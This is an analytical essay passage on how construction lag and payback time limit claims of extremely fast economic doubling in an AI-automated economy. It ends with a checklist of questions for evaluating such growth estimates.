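Long build times are a much stronger argument against extremely fast growth. Wiblin summarizes one of Shulman's claims as saying that the economy could double every couple of months. He doubts that anyone could build thousands of nuclear power stations in that time, when the world now builds about a dozen a year. Shulman answers that a larger economy would have more workers and machines to build them. This is a good answer about the number of power stations, but not about how long each one takes to build.

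Doubling every two months would require a payback of six days with a one-year build, or about four hours with a two-year build. If every plant took six years to build, as in the nuclear example earlier, the payback would have to be three-thousandths of a second. An economy that doubled every two months could not rely on such plants for much of its growth, however many robots it had. It would need power stations that can be built within months, which is one reason Binder chose solar panels over nuclear reactors for his fastest design.

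Build time is also good evidence about the near future. The forum post on chip manufacturing predicts only a modest speed-up over two to three years. Most of the chip factories that will open in that period are already under construction, so long build times support this prediction, but not a forecast of slow growth over the following 20 years.

Davidson and Hadshar use delay to argue that industry will grow more slowly than AI software. They say that a factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train, and that a newly trained system can run as millions of copies at once, while a million robots would take years to make. The first comparison is about construction lag, but the second is mostly about payback time, because another copy of a program needs almost no new goods if the computers already exist. Both differences favour software, but faster construction would remove only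 the first.

### Questions to ask about an estimate

A few questions are enough to check most claims of this kind:

1. **Does the calculation use money or goods?** If it divides a machine's price by a human wage, the result is a financial payback.
2. **Which goods does it count?** Davidson and Hadshar mention that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. Those industries bought most of what they needed from others that were growing much more slowly, so their record does not give a doubling time for the whole base.
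3. **Does the cost include new factories?** To correct for fast growth, multiply the factory's share of the price by the write-off period times the growth rate.
4. **Is the answer a payback time or a doubling time?** A calculation that gives exactly one year for both has probably left out the factor of 0.69 and the construction lag.
5. **How long does a plant take to build, and when do the materials go in?** A lag of a few months matters little when payback takes two years and a great deal when it takes two weeks.
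6. **How much output is left for growth?** Replacement and consumption both reduce it, and value added includes both.
7. **Does the estimate describe the first doubling or a later one?** The first would be slower.
8. **What payback would the claimed speed require?** For even spending, divide the build time by 2^(L/T) - 1. If someone expects an economy with one-year builds to double every six months, the payback has to be four months. A sceptic then has to explain why four months is too short, and a believer has to show that the whole base, including its mines and power stations, could achieve it.
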